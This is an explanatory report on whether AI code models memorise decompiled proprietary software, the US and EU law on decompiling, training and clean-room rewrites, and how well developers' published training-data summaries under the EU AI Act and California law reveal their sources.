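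For a closer comparison in SRE-Bench, Spence and colleagues changed about 200 lines of gzip, a widely used open-source compressor. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both solved all eight builds, in about ten minutes and for $2 to $3 each. On the benchmark's own private compressor, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of eight builds and GPT-5.5 solved three. Each build took them about an hour and a half and cost $24 to $31.

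Spence and colleagues attribute the difference largely to gzip's public source. It is hard to tell how much that contributed, because the private compressor is also more complicated, with six modified compression algorithms and its own error correction. Both models also solved every build of a third compressor, which was private but only about 1,100 lines long, so success may mean only that a program is easy, not that the model remembers it.

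OpenAI's security tests have the same problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws, but 39.0% on a new version that uses flaws from June to August 2026. Some of that drop may be because the model could no longer rely on recall, but OpenAI says that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules.

Having seen a program's source in training doesn't guarantee that a model can use it, either. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* makes this point about a test in which agents rebuild public programs that they can run but not read. A model may fail to connect the behaviour it observes with the source it was trained on. Vetto compares this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction can't recall it in the other.

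### Comparing public and private programs

A better test would compare two groups of commercial programs. The first would be programs whose decompiled source volunteers published well before the model's training cutoff, the date of its newest training data. The second would be programs whose source, original or decompiled, has never been public, and their owners would have to agree to the test. The groups should match in language, compiler, optimisation, size, age and protection.

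The tester would pick functions at random from both groups and give the model the same time and tools for each, with no internet access or project files. An attempt would succeed if the model's source compiled to the original instructions. An older model, trained before anyone published the first group's source, would attempt the same functions. If it also did better on the first group, those programs would probably just be easier.

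The results might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Source public | Source never public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 156 of 200 (78%) | 124 of 200 (62%) | 16 points |
| Older model | 90 of 200 (45%) | 78 of 200 (39%) | 6 points |

The newer model's gap is 16 points, but judging by the older model, 6 of those probably come from easier programs. That leaves an estimated 10 points from recall. The newer model still rebuilt 62% of the functions it couldn't have seen, so recall would explain only a small part of its success.

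Even the 10 points are uncertain. If every result is independent, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the true figure could be zero. With 1,000 functions in each group and the same percentages, the margin would shrink to about 6 points. In practice the margin would be wider, because functions from the same program tend to succeed or fail together, so adding more programs would be better than taking more functions from a few.

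Several things could distort the comparison:

- **Fame:** popular games have fan wikis and modding guides, which can tell a model what a program does without containing any of its source.
- **Selection:** volunteers tend to choose programs they can decompile, often with a known compiler. The older model corrects for this only roughly, since a weak model may fail on easy and hard functions alike.
- **Names:** removing function names from the binaries cost the four weakest models on SRE-Bench 50% to 71% of their scores, but cost GPT-6 Astra nothing. The tester should remove them from both groups.
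- **Size:** *Humans vs. Machines* found that the decompiled text of some real binaries doesn't fit even in a million-token context, the amount a model can read at once. Depending on the type of binary, this affected between 1.9% and 39.1% of them.
- **Shared code:** a private game may use the same engine as a public one.
- **Hidden exposure:** the private group's source may have leaked, or its owner may have sold it. Running the test through a developer's service also sends that developer the binaries' contents, so the programs may not stay unseen for the next model.

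The most serious limitation is that general training on decompiled software could help the model equally with both groups. If a developer had bought private repositories full of decompiled code, or used thousands of commercial binaries for reinforcement learning, the model would decompile everything better, and the gap between the groups might not change. A small gap is therefore no evidence that the developer avoided such material.

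A large gap that survived these checks would be good evidence that the model had learned from the published source of those programs, or from close copies of it. A function name that a volunteer had invented and that appears nowhere in the binary would be even stronger evidence if the model produced it. Direct tests of recall are designed to find this kind of evidence.

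## What the law says about decompiling software and training on the result

The law treats decompiling software, training a model on the result and producing similar code as separate acts. Suppose a hobbyist decompiles a commercial game and posts the source, an AI company trains a model on it, and the model later writes a similar function for a customer. The hobbyist may have had a right to decompile the game but not to publish the result. The AI company may have a defence for training on the source, though perhaps not for how it got its copy. The customer's function could infringe copyright even if the training was lawful.

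A developer can infringe US copyright without knowing it, but deliberate infringement raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. Trade secret claims usually depend on whether the developer knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained the code improperly. A developer that searches its data can remove a stolen program before training, but if it finds the program and trains on it anyway, it is in a worse legal position than if it had not searched.

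### Decompiling in the United States

Decompiling a program involves copying it, which requires permission or an exception to copyright. The main US exception is fair use, which depends on the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade disassembled Sega's game code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's Genesis console. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that this was fair use because Accolade had a legitimate reason to study the code and no other way to get at its unprotected ideas and functions. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), the same court ruled that it was also fair use for Connectix to repeatedly copy the PlayStation's built-in software while writing a program to run PlayStation games on a Mac.

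Both companies copied code as a step towards a new product, whereas a volunteer who publishes a matching decompilation is distributing the copy itself, which is harder to defend. Take-Two sued programmers in 2021 for posting reverse-engineered source for two Grand Theft Auto games, but the case ended without a ruling on fair use. No court appears to have decided whether publishing a complete decompiled program can be fair use, or whether making training data is a legitimate reason to decompile one.

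Many software licences forbid reverse engineering, and fair use doesn't necessarily excuse breaking a contract. The Federal Circuit enforced such a term in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), but in *Vault v. Quaid* (1988) the Fifth Circuit held that federal copyright law overrode a Louisiana statute that let sellers ban decompilation. Licence terms bind only people who agreed to them, so a developer that copies a decompiled game from GitHub usually has no contract with the game's owner.

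An AI developer may have a contract with the website it scrapes. Reddit sued Anthropic for breach of contract, among other things, alleging that Anthropic scraped its posts for training. Mondaq's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* reports that a federal judge sent the case back to state court in March 2026, agreeing with Reddit that these were not copyright claims. The judge did not decide whether Anthropic had broken a contract.

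Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) also prohibits bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. One exception lets a lawful user bypass a lock to make another program compatible. Regulators can add temporary exemptions every three years, next in 2027, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026).

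Appeals courts disagree about whether liability under section 1201 requires a connection to copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit held in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that it doesn't, but the Federal Circuit requires one. In the Ninth Circuit, a person who breaks a game's encryption could therefore be liable even if decompiling the game would have been fair use. An AI company that later collects the code didn't break the encryption itself, but a company whose agents unpack protected binaries during training might have done so.

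### Decompiling in the European Union

The EU's Software Directive (2009/24/EC) has specific rules for decompilation. Article 5 lets a lawful user study a running program to work out the ideas behind it. It also lets a lawful buyer copy or alter a program when necessary to use it as intended, including to correct errors, although a contract can restrict this right.

Article 6 permits decompilation without the owner's consent, even if the licence forbids it, when it is indispensable for making an independently created program work with other software. The information needed for this must not already be readily available, and the user may decompile only the necessary parts.

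*Top System v Belgium* (2021) slightly widened buyers' right to decompile software. A Belgian government recruitment office had decompiled a supplier's software to disable a faulty function. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors under Article 5 without meeting the conditions in Article 6. The buyer may decompile only as much as the correction requires, and must follow any contract terms about how to make the correction.

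These rights don't extend to collecting training data. A user who decompiles a program under Article 6 may use the information only for compatibility and share it only when compatibility requires it. An engineer who decompiled a supplier's driver to fix a compatibility problem may have acted lawfully, but Article 6 would not allow the engineer's employer to sell the output to an AI developer.

### Trade secrets

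Copyright protects the way someone has written a program. Trade secret law protects valuable information, which can include an algorithm, that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016), reverse engineering is not an improper way to learn a secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016) also lets people take apart a product that is on public sale or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid legal duty not to.

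If a buyer recovers code from a lawfully bought product and tells nobody, the code remains secret from everyone else, and its owner can still sue a thief. Publishing the code where anyone can read it normally ends the secrecy. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court reversed an order against posting a DVD decryption program because the program had already spread widely online.

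A published decompilation reveals only what the binary contained, so the original comments and design notes can stay secret. In the EU, a valid licence ban on reverse engineering can make it unlawful. US courts have not settled whether reverse engineering in breach of a mass-market licence is an "improper" way to acquire a trade secret.

Leaked source code is riskier for a developer than decompiled code, because theft is clearly improper and the developer may have reason to know the code was stolen. No court appears to have decided whether training a model on a trade secret counts as using it, or whether releasing a model that can reproduce the secret counts as disclosing it.

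### Training in the United States

Two California judges ruled in June 2025 that training AI models on books was fair use, but they treated pirated copies differently. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup approved the training but did not excuse Anthropic for building a library of pirated books, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, and Mills reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026) that the settlement won approval in July 2026. Mills presents the settlement as a benchmark for training on unlicensed material, but Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use, so Anthropic's remaining legal exposure came from how it had acquired and kept the books.

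Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after Alsup's decision. He found Meta's use highly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the books. The thirteen authors who sued therefore had to win decisively on market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), and they had no evidence of it. Alsup had considered the downloading separately from the training, but Chhabria judged Meta's downloads from pirate libraries by their eventual purpose. He left open a claim that Meta had shared books with others while downloading them. The authors have asked for permission to appeal, Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports.

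The AI company lost in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractor used Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of legal points, to write about 25,000 memos for training. A district court held in 2025 that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes, and the Third Circuit upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

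Ross's system returned passages from existing court opinions and did not write new text, so the decision may not extend to code models. Madigan, writing for a rightsholders' group in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), thinks it could. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court damaged fair use and was wrong to find the headnotes protectable.

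A software company could try to use *Ross* against a developer whose model writes replacements for the company's product. The Office and Adobe clones of autumn 2026 might be evidence of lost sales, but the company would have to show that training on its code contributed to the clones, since a model with good general programming skills might have produced them anyway. Sales of private repositories could support another argument that unlicensed training deprives code owners of licence fees. According to Mills, the Third Circuit gave weight to licensing markets that exist or are emerging.

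In a group of copyright lawsuits in New York, OpenAI and other defendants are using the old reverse-engineering cases to defend training itself. They have asked the judge to rule in their favour without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in a brief that the reverse-engineering cases are different.

The comparison is partly apt, because Accolade and Connectix also copied whole programs while developing new products. But they did so to find the facts they needed for compatibility. A developer trains a model on code partly so that the model can write similar code, which is further from what the Ninth Circuit approved. None of these fair use rulings on AI concerned software, and no US court appears to have decided whether training on source code is fair use.

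### Training in the European Union

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. Article 4 covers everyone, including companies, but copyright owners can opt out. Only Article 4 applies to the rights in computer programs, so a university that copies proprietary code for training can't simply rely on the research exception.

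The Court of Justice has not yet decided whether Article 4 covers the training of AI models. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, said that it generally does (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). In the case, a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, accuses Google of using its articles to train Gemini. Szpunar's opinion does not bind the court, and he describes some of his views on such questions as provisional (Szpunar, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, 2026).

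Szpunar advised the court not to answer the training questions, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. A software company could also struggle to show that a developer had trained a model on its code, unless a court orders the developer to let the company inspect the training data.

Article 4 applies only to "lawfully accessible" works. In Szpunar's view, this rules out collecting from plainly illegal sources such as pirate sites (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). People post infringing code on GitHub, although it is not a pirate site. No court appears to have decided whether a decompiled program uploaded without permission is lawfully accessible, or whether an opt-out on the owner's website applies to a copy that someone else posted.

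### When a model writes similar code

Copyright in a program covers its expression but not what it does. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012), and US courts also set aside functional elements before comparing two programs. In the `late_fee` example, the 14-day grace period and the fee cap are business rules. A model that wrote the same rules in its own arrangement would probably not infringe. Copying the function word for word would be riskier, although there are few ways to write something that short.

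If a model has memorised text, the model itself may also count as a copy. A Munich court held in November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they could reproduce, and that the data mining exception didn't cover those copies. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. These first-instance rulings concerned different laws and different kinds of model, and neither involved software.

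The best-known lawsuit over code models, *Doe v. GitHub*, will not settle these questions. Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because the coding assistants Copilot and Codex could reproduce their open-source code without their names and licence terms. By 2026 the remaining claims were two for breach of contract and one under section 1202(b) of the DMCA, which prohibits removing such information. The programmers never sued for copyright infringement.

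On September 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the DMCA claim. Miller wrote in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) that the assistants create new works that never had notices, rather than removing notices from an existing copy. The court declined to consider an "input" theory, about what happened to the code on its way into the model, because the programmers had forfeited it. After the ruling, developers can still face other claims. CCIA, an industry group that supported the defendants, acknowledges in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that close similarity can still be evidence that someone removed a notice.

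Owners of decompiled programs would have trouble using section 1202(b) in any case. A copyright notice in a source comment disappears when the program is compiled, so the person who decompiles it has no such notice to remove. The remaining contract claims rest on open-source licences, which don't cover proprietary code.

### Clean rooms

A programmer who independently writes the same code as someone else has not infringed copyright. A clean room is a way to prove that this happened:

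1. One team studies the original program and describes what it does, without copying its code.
2. A lawyer or another reviewer checks the description and removes anything that reveals how the original is written.
3. A second team, whose members have never seen the original, writes the new program from the description.
4. Both teams keep records of what they received and when.

Phoenix Technologies used this clean-room method in the 1980s to clone the built-in software of the IBM PC. The law doesn't require it, and Connectix won its case against Sony even though its engineers had worked directly with Sony's code. But the method helps a company explain similarities between the two programs, because the second team can't have copied code it never saw.

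Replacing the second team with an AI model undermines that argument if the model was trained on the original code. Keeping that code out of the prompt doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Even a developer that has never collected a program's source may have trained its model on someone's decompilation of it, so anyone selling a clean-room rewrite needs to know what was in the model's training data. A failed clean room doesn't prove infringement, though, because the new code must also contain protected expression from the original.

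### The chardet dispute

These issues came up in March 2026, when Dan Blanchard released version 7.0.0 of chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding. Its original author, Mark Pilgrim, had published it under the LGPL, an open-source licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Blanchard, who had maintained the library for more than a decade, used Claude Code to rewrite it and released the new version under the more permissive MIT licence, as Corbet (2026) describes in *The relicensing of chardet*.

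*Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026) quotes Pilgrim's objection that the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the old code, so this was not a clean-room rewrite, and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights. The old code was probably also in Claude's training data, because the library is public and widely used.

Blanchard's supporters stress how different the new code is. Ronacher (2026), a programmer who had long wanted a different licence and admits bias, says that Blanchard pointed the model only at the library's public interface and tests. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* reports that Blanchard published the design documents and, using the plagiarism detector JPlag, found an average similarity of 0.04% between the new code and the old. ShiftMag still faults Blanchard for releasing the rewrite under the same package name.

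Richard Fontana, who co-wrote LGPLv3, saw no basis for requiring version 7.0.0 to use the LGPL. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he noted that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected material from earlier versions in the new one.

Pilgrim and Fontana could both be right. The rewrite was not strictly a clean-room rewrite, but that matters less if the new version contains none of the old expression. The JPlag score is good evidence against widespread copying, although an average could miss one copied function. No one had taken legal action by mid-March, according to *License Laundering with a Large Language Model* (2026), and no court appears to have decided whether a model's rewrite of a program can count as independent if the model was trained on that program.

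Anyone could compare the chardet rewrite with the old source because that source was public. A company that uses AI to rewrite a proprietary program usually can't compare its code with the original source. The original program's owner can, but only if it obtains the new source or decompiles the new program.

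## What developers record and publish about their training data

Whether a rewrite counts as independent, or whether a developer knew it was training on stolen code, can depend on what was in the training set. Only the developer can check this directly. Outsiders have to rely on the summaries developers publish under EU and Californian law, which are too general to show whether a model was trained on a particular decompiled program. Even a developer with complete records could miss decompiled code, because the records show where a file came from but not how it was produced.

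### What a usable record contains

A large training set contains billions of documents, so a developer needs a searchable record for each file. Take the billing program with the `late_fee` function. Suppose a customer decompiles it, has an AI model tidy the code, and posts the result on GitHub with a note explaining where it came from. Another user copies the source files into a new repository called `open-billing` and adds the permissive MIT licence. An AI company's crawler then collects the copy. A good record for one of its files might look like this:

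| Field | Entry (invented) | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | `src/fees.c` in the `open-billing` repository, with its version number | Finding the original page again |
| Date collected | May 14, 2025 | Ruling out models trained earlier |
| Hash | `9b3f...` | Finding identical copies |
| Licence evidence | A saved copy of the MIT licence file | Showing what the company relied on |
| Supplier | None (the company's own crawler) | Knowing whom to ask about purchased data |
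| Processing steps | Removed email addresses, merged with three near-duplicates | Explaining how the training text differs from the file |
| Training runs | Pre-training run 7, two passes | Showing that a model trained on the file |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single character produces a different one. The company should keep the hash of the file as collected and another for each processed version. Otherwise, removing one email address from the training text would stop its hash from matching that of the file on GitHub.

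Training runs need their own entry because developers often collect more data than they use. Training software also tends to join files and cut the result into pieces of equal length. If the company logs only the pieces, it may be able to show that it had `fees.c` but not that a particular model trained on it.

The leading commercial developers don't publish records like this, so outsiders can't tell how complete they are.

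### Where the trail breaks

Every entry in the example is accurate, but none shows that the code came from a decompiler. That information was lost before the crawler collected the files, when the second user copied them without the customer's note or the repository's history.

Saving more of each repository would help developers identify decompiled code. Matching decompilation projects are often easy to recognise from their build scripts, which require a copy of the original game, but those scripts are missing when someone copies only the source files. If the crawler had also collected the customer's repository, the hash would link the two copies of `fees.c`, unless the second user had changed the file, even just by adding a licence notice at the top.

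Removing duplicates can destroy information that the company collected. Developers merge near-duplicates so that a model doesn't train repeatedly on the same text. Suppose the crawler found four versions of `fees.c`, including the customer's, and the software keeps a different one, perhaps because its licence is the clearest. If the software also discards the records of the other three, the customer's note is lost. When the billing company later complains about the customer's repository, the AI company searches for that address, finds nothing, and wrongly replies that it never used the code. It could avoid this by keeping the address and hash of every copy it merges.

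Purchased data usually arrives in large batches, and the buyer's record may contain only the seller's name, a contract and a delivery date. The buyer can demand details about each file, but a bankrupt seller may have no engineers left to provide them.

Synthetic data can also hide where code came from. If a model translates `fees.c` into Python for a training exercise, the new file has a new hash and no web address. Its record can correctly name the model that wrote it without mentioning the billing program. To preserve the connection, the company would need to store the C file's hash with the Python version. If the model wrote similar code from what it had learned in training, there would be no source file to record. The company would have to investigate that model's training data, which it probably couldn't do if another developer had made the model.

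A match in the records is strong evidence that the company collected a file, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that it didn't. If entries for purchased or synthetic data are missing, the company can at least see that it doesn't know where the data came from. A re-uploaded file is more misleading because its record can look complete.

### Fully open training data

Apertus, a Swiss family of models, shows how much more outsiders can learn when a developer trains on public data. Version 1.5 comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and its training text came to 17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). The Institute names each of its main datasets, including a large collection of code from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and usually gives a link and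 a licence. It has also published the software that prepared version 1's text data, and promises to do the same for version 1.5.

The owner of the billing program could search these datasets without asking the Institute for anything. The search might well find decompiled code, because a file like `fees.c`, with its MIT licence, could pass the Institute's licence filter.

Licence labels can be confusing even in a careful summary. The Institute says it excluded "sharealike" licences, which require modified versions to keep the same terms, but it lists one speech dataset as "CC-BY-SA / CC-BY", where "SA" stands for share-alike. It may have used only the CC-BY part, and anyone can check this in the data.

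The Institute also left parts of the form blank. It ticked "yes" for crawlers and synthetic data, but did not name the crawlers, the sites or the models that generated the synthetic text.

Access to the data is especially useful for Apertus because the Institute trained the models to memorise less. It used Goldfish loss, which skips about one token in 50 when adjusting the model and is meant to stop it from reproducing passages longer than about 50 tokens word for word. If this works, a test for memorised code would often find nothing, even for a file in the training set.

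The European Open Source AI Index distinguishes four things a developer can disclose: a list of sources, the exact mixture of data, the filtering method and the full dataset. It describes a list of sources as mainly useful for assessing rights. A publisher can use such a list because its articles appear on its own website, but the owner of a decompiled program may not know which repository contains it, and would then need the full dataset or someone who can search it.

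### The EU's template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train each general-purpose model they release in the EU. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training, from pre-training to post-training, and asks for:

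- the amount of data of each kind, in one of three bands (for text, under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion)
- the names of large public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3% of the public data of that kind, and a general description of the rest
- whether the developer licensed private data from rightsholders, and a general description of any other private data (it must name those datasets only if they are already publicly known)
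- the crawlers' names, the collection dates and the top 10% of web domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies
- whether the developer trained on user data, and from which products
- whether it used synthetic data, and which models wrote it

Developers don't have to list individual works in their summaries. The rules took effect for new models on August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

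A developer could complete this form fully and honestly without revealing any decompiled code. If its public text datasets came to 10 trillion tokens, it would have to name only those with more than 300 billion. A decompiled game with 500,000 lines of source, at ten tokens a line, has about 5 million tokens, so it is 60,000 times too small. The list of domains wouldn't reveal the game either, because the template asks for entries such as "example.com", and a single entry for github.com would cover every public repository on the site.

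Some decompiled code might fall outside the relevant fields. The Commission doesn't count using AI to "clean or enrich" existing data as making synthetic data. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers decompiler output after a model has improved its names and comments. The form also leaves out material that a model only reads while in use, unless the model learns from it. It is unclear how that applies to a file that an agent opens during reinforcement learning, when the developer trains on the agent's answer but not on the file.

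The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether a model was trained on a specific work. Rightsholders would have to prove that in court, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out. The Commission recommends that developers voluntarily tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped particular domains. That could help a newspaper, but the owner of the billing program would learn only that the developer had scraped GitHub.

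### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), it requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers twelve subjects. These include how they acquired and cleaned the data, and whether it contains copyrighted, private or synthetic material.

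A developer's answer on whether its training data includes copyrighted material is almost useless for identifying proprietary code. Copyright also protects most open-source software, so nearly any developer that trained on code would have to answer yes.

Orr finds the early disclosures broad and vague. In its disclosure, for example, OpenAI mentions public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, data labelled by people and user data, but doesn't tell copyright owners whether it used their work.

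xAI argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal court in California ruled against the company in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the EU on September 3, 2026. The first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated the day before. OpenAI reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including source code. It names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and describes the rest, including source code, in general terms.

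OpenAI gives categories, not domain names, for the sites its crawler visited. They include "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories" and document-sharing services. GitHub might fall under technical repositories, but OpenAI doesn't name it. The European Commission's notice describes the list of domains as a summary in narrative form, which gives developers some room to argue that categories are enough. However, the template asks for domain names and suggests providing them as a downloadable file, and the Commission's *General FAQ* says that rightsholders will receive a list. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this requirement.

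OpenAI gives the crawling period as "approximately March 2013 – May 2026". OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so someone else must have collected the pages from before then, unless the start date is a mistake.

The entries on private data are even vaguer. When asked whether it has licensed data from rightsholders, OpenAI added a box marked "other" instead of ticking "yes" or "no", and described partnerships that "may include" access to non-public content. It ticked "yes" for private datasets from other third parties, which it says cover "a diverse set of domains and contexts". That description could fit datasets that include a defunct startup's repositories as well as datasets that contain no code.

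OpenAI says it may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT and Codex, depending on their settings. Someone who decompiled a commercial program with Codex in June 2026 and hadn't opted out could therefore have added the decompiled code to the training data. OpenAI doesn't report how many coding sessions it trained on, if any, or whether it removed other companies' code from them.

Its synthetic data came from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and several unnamed models, which may have written coding examples among other things. It doesn't disclose what was in those models' prompts.

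OpenAI's listed safeguards would do little to keep decompiled software out of its training data. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website can refuse crawlers. But a company that ships only binaries has no page of source code to protect, and it can't edit GitHub's robots.txt to block decompiled copies posted there. OpenAI also uses a US government list of piracy markets to exclude whole domains, but this would remove a decompiled game on GitHub only if OpenAI excluded all of GitHub. OpenAI may also use hash-matching against illegal content. This can find exact copies of known files, but OpenAI would first need those files or their hashes.

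### Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic is somewhat more specific about public code. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (July 23, 2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, mentions Common Crawl and datasets "available through platforms like GitHub and HuggingFace" (the latter is a site for sharing models and datasets). Anthropic also lists open-source software among the main types of site that its crawler visited.

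Anthropic's summary of its training data names GitHub, which makes it more likely that the data included decompiled code, but the summary doesn't identify the datasets or the repositories in them. Anthropic gives types of site and mentions endings such as .com and .org instead of listing domains.

Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions if users allow it or send in feedback about them. It may also use data from its employees' work with internal models. An employee who decompiled a program with one of those models could create training data that no customer had agreed to share, though Anthropic may well filter out such sessions.

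Both companies also bought or otherwise obtained private data. The table shows their answers alongside the main ways decompiled code could reach a model.

| Route | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Information that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code | Source code from unnamed public datasets | Unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face, and sites with open-source software | A list of repositories |
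| Private code | Private data from unnamed third parties | Private data from unnamed third parties | The sellers, and whether they supplied code |
| Users' sessions | ChatGPT and Codex, depending on settings | Chats and coding sessions, with permission or feedback | Whether the sessions contained decompiled files |
| Text that another model wrote | Three named generations of GPT, and other models | Unnamed models, some of them internal | The files in those models' prompts |
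| Scored tasks | Data created by OpenAI and its vendors | Prompts used in reinforcement learning | The repositories and binaries in the tasks |

OpenAI could publish the same summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data whether or not the data included decompiled programs. In either case, the text would exceed 10 trillion tokens and include source code, and Common Crawl would be the only dataset large enough to name. Anthropic's summary would also be the same in both cases. The collection dates hardly help, because both companies kept collecting data until shortly before release.

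### How researchers grade the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades published summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its method, which splits the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer has given its contact details. An evaluator gives each answer 1 if sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, and important questions count for more.

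The checks produce two grades, one for transparency (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) and one for usefulness (accessibility and ease of understanding). In the first study, one researcher scored each summary and a second went through the results with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weaker evidence that the scores are reliable than if they had scored the summaries separately.

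A search in January 2026 found only five documents to assess, and none from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. One was a Microsoft document that the company hadn't explicitly labelled as a public summary. Apertus scored highest, with 92.90% for transparency and 97.14% for usefulness.

Many more appeared as enforcement approached. Maynard, who keeps a dataset of the summaries, counted eleven models from seven developers at one point. OpenAI dated OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) July 29, 2026, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) July 30, although it had released GPT-5.2 the previous December. By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, of which it had graded 64. These are some of its grades:

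| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus v1.5 (Swiss AI Initiative) | B+ | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (NVIDIA) | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI earned more than a C+ on either measure.

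The Lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. They include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Devstral 2, a coding model from the French company Mistral. This list is preliminary, and the Lab may have missed some summaries. Developers don't publish them in a consistent place, and finding them was the hardest part of the Lab's work.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) scored Anthropic's section on private data at 27% for completeness and 100% for correctness. A high correctness score means that the evaluators found no problem with the answer as written. The Lab had no access to Anthropic's data, so it could not have confirmed what the company bought.

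The totals also depend on how the Lab combines its scores. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as an average of the eight sections. For Claude Opus 5, a simple average gives about 60% for transparency and 59% for usefulness, but the Lab published 56.45% and 48.92%. The Lab seems to weight some sections more heavily, which lowers the usefulness grade from roughly a C to a D+. This half-grade change matters less than the large differences between models.

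A summary can score well even if the public can learn little from it about the data. The image company Bria AI says it trained its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. Bria's summary scored 94.74% for usefulness in the first study. A developer that trained a code model entirely on licensed private repositories could score equally well without naming any of them.

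### The AI Office's inquiry

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on August 26 that the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published a summary or hadn't answered earlier informal questions about copyright, but she didn't name them. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one, and can be fined if it still doesn't answer.

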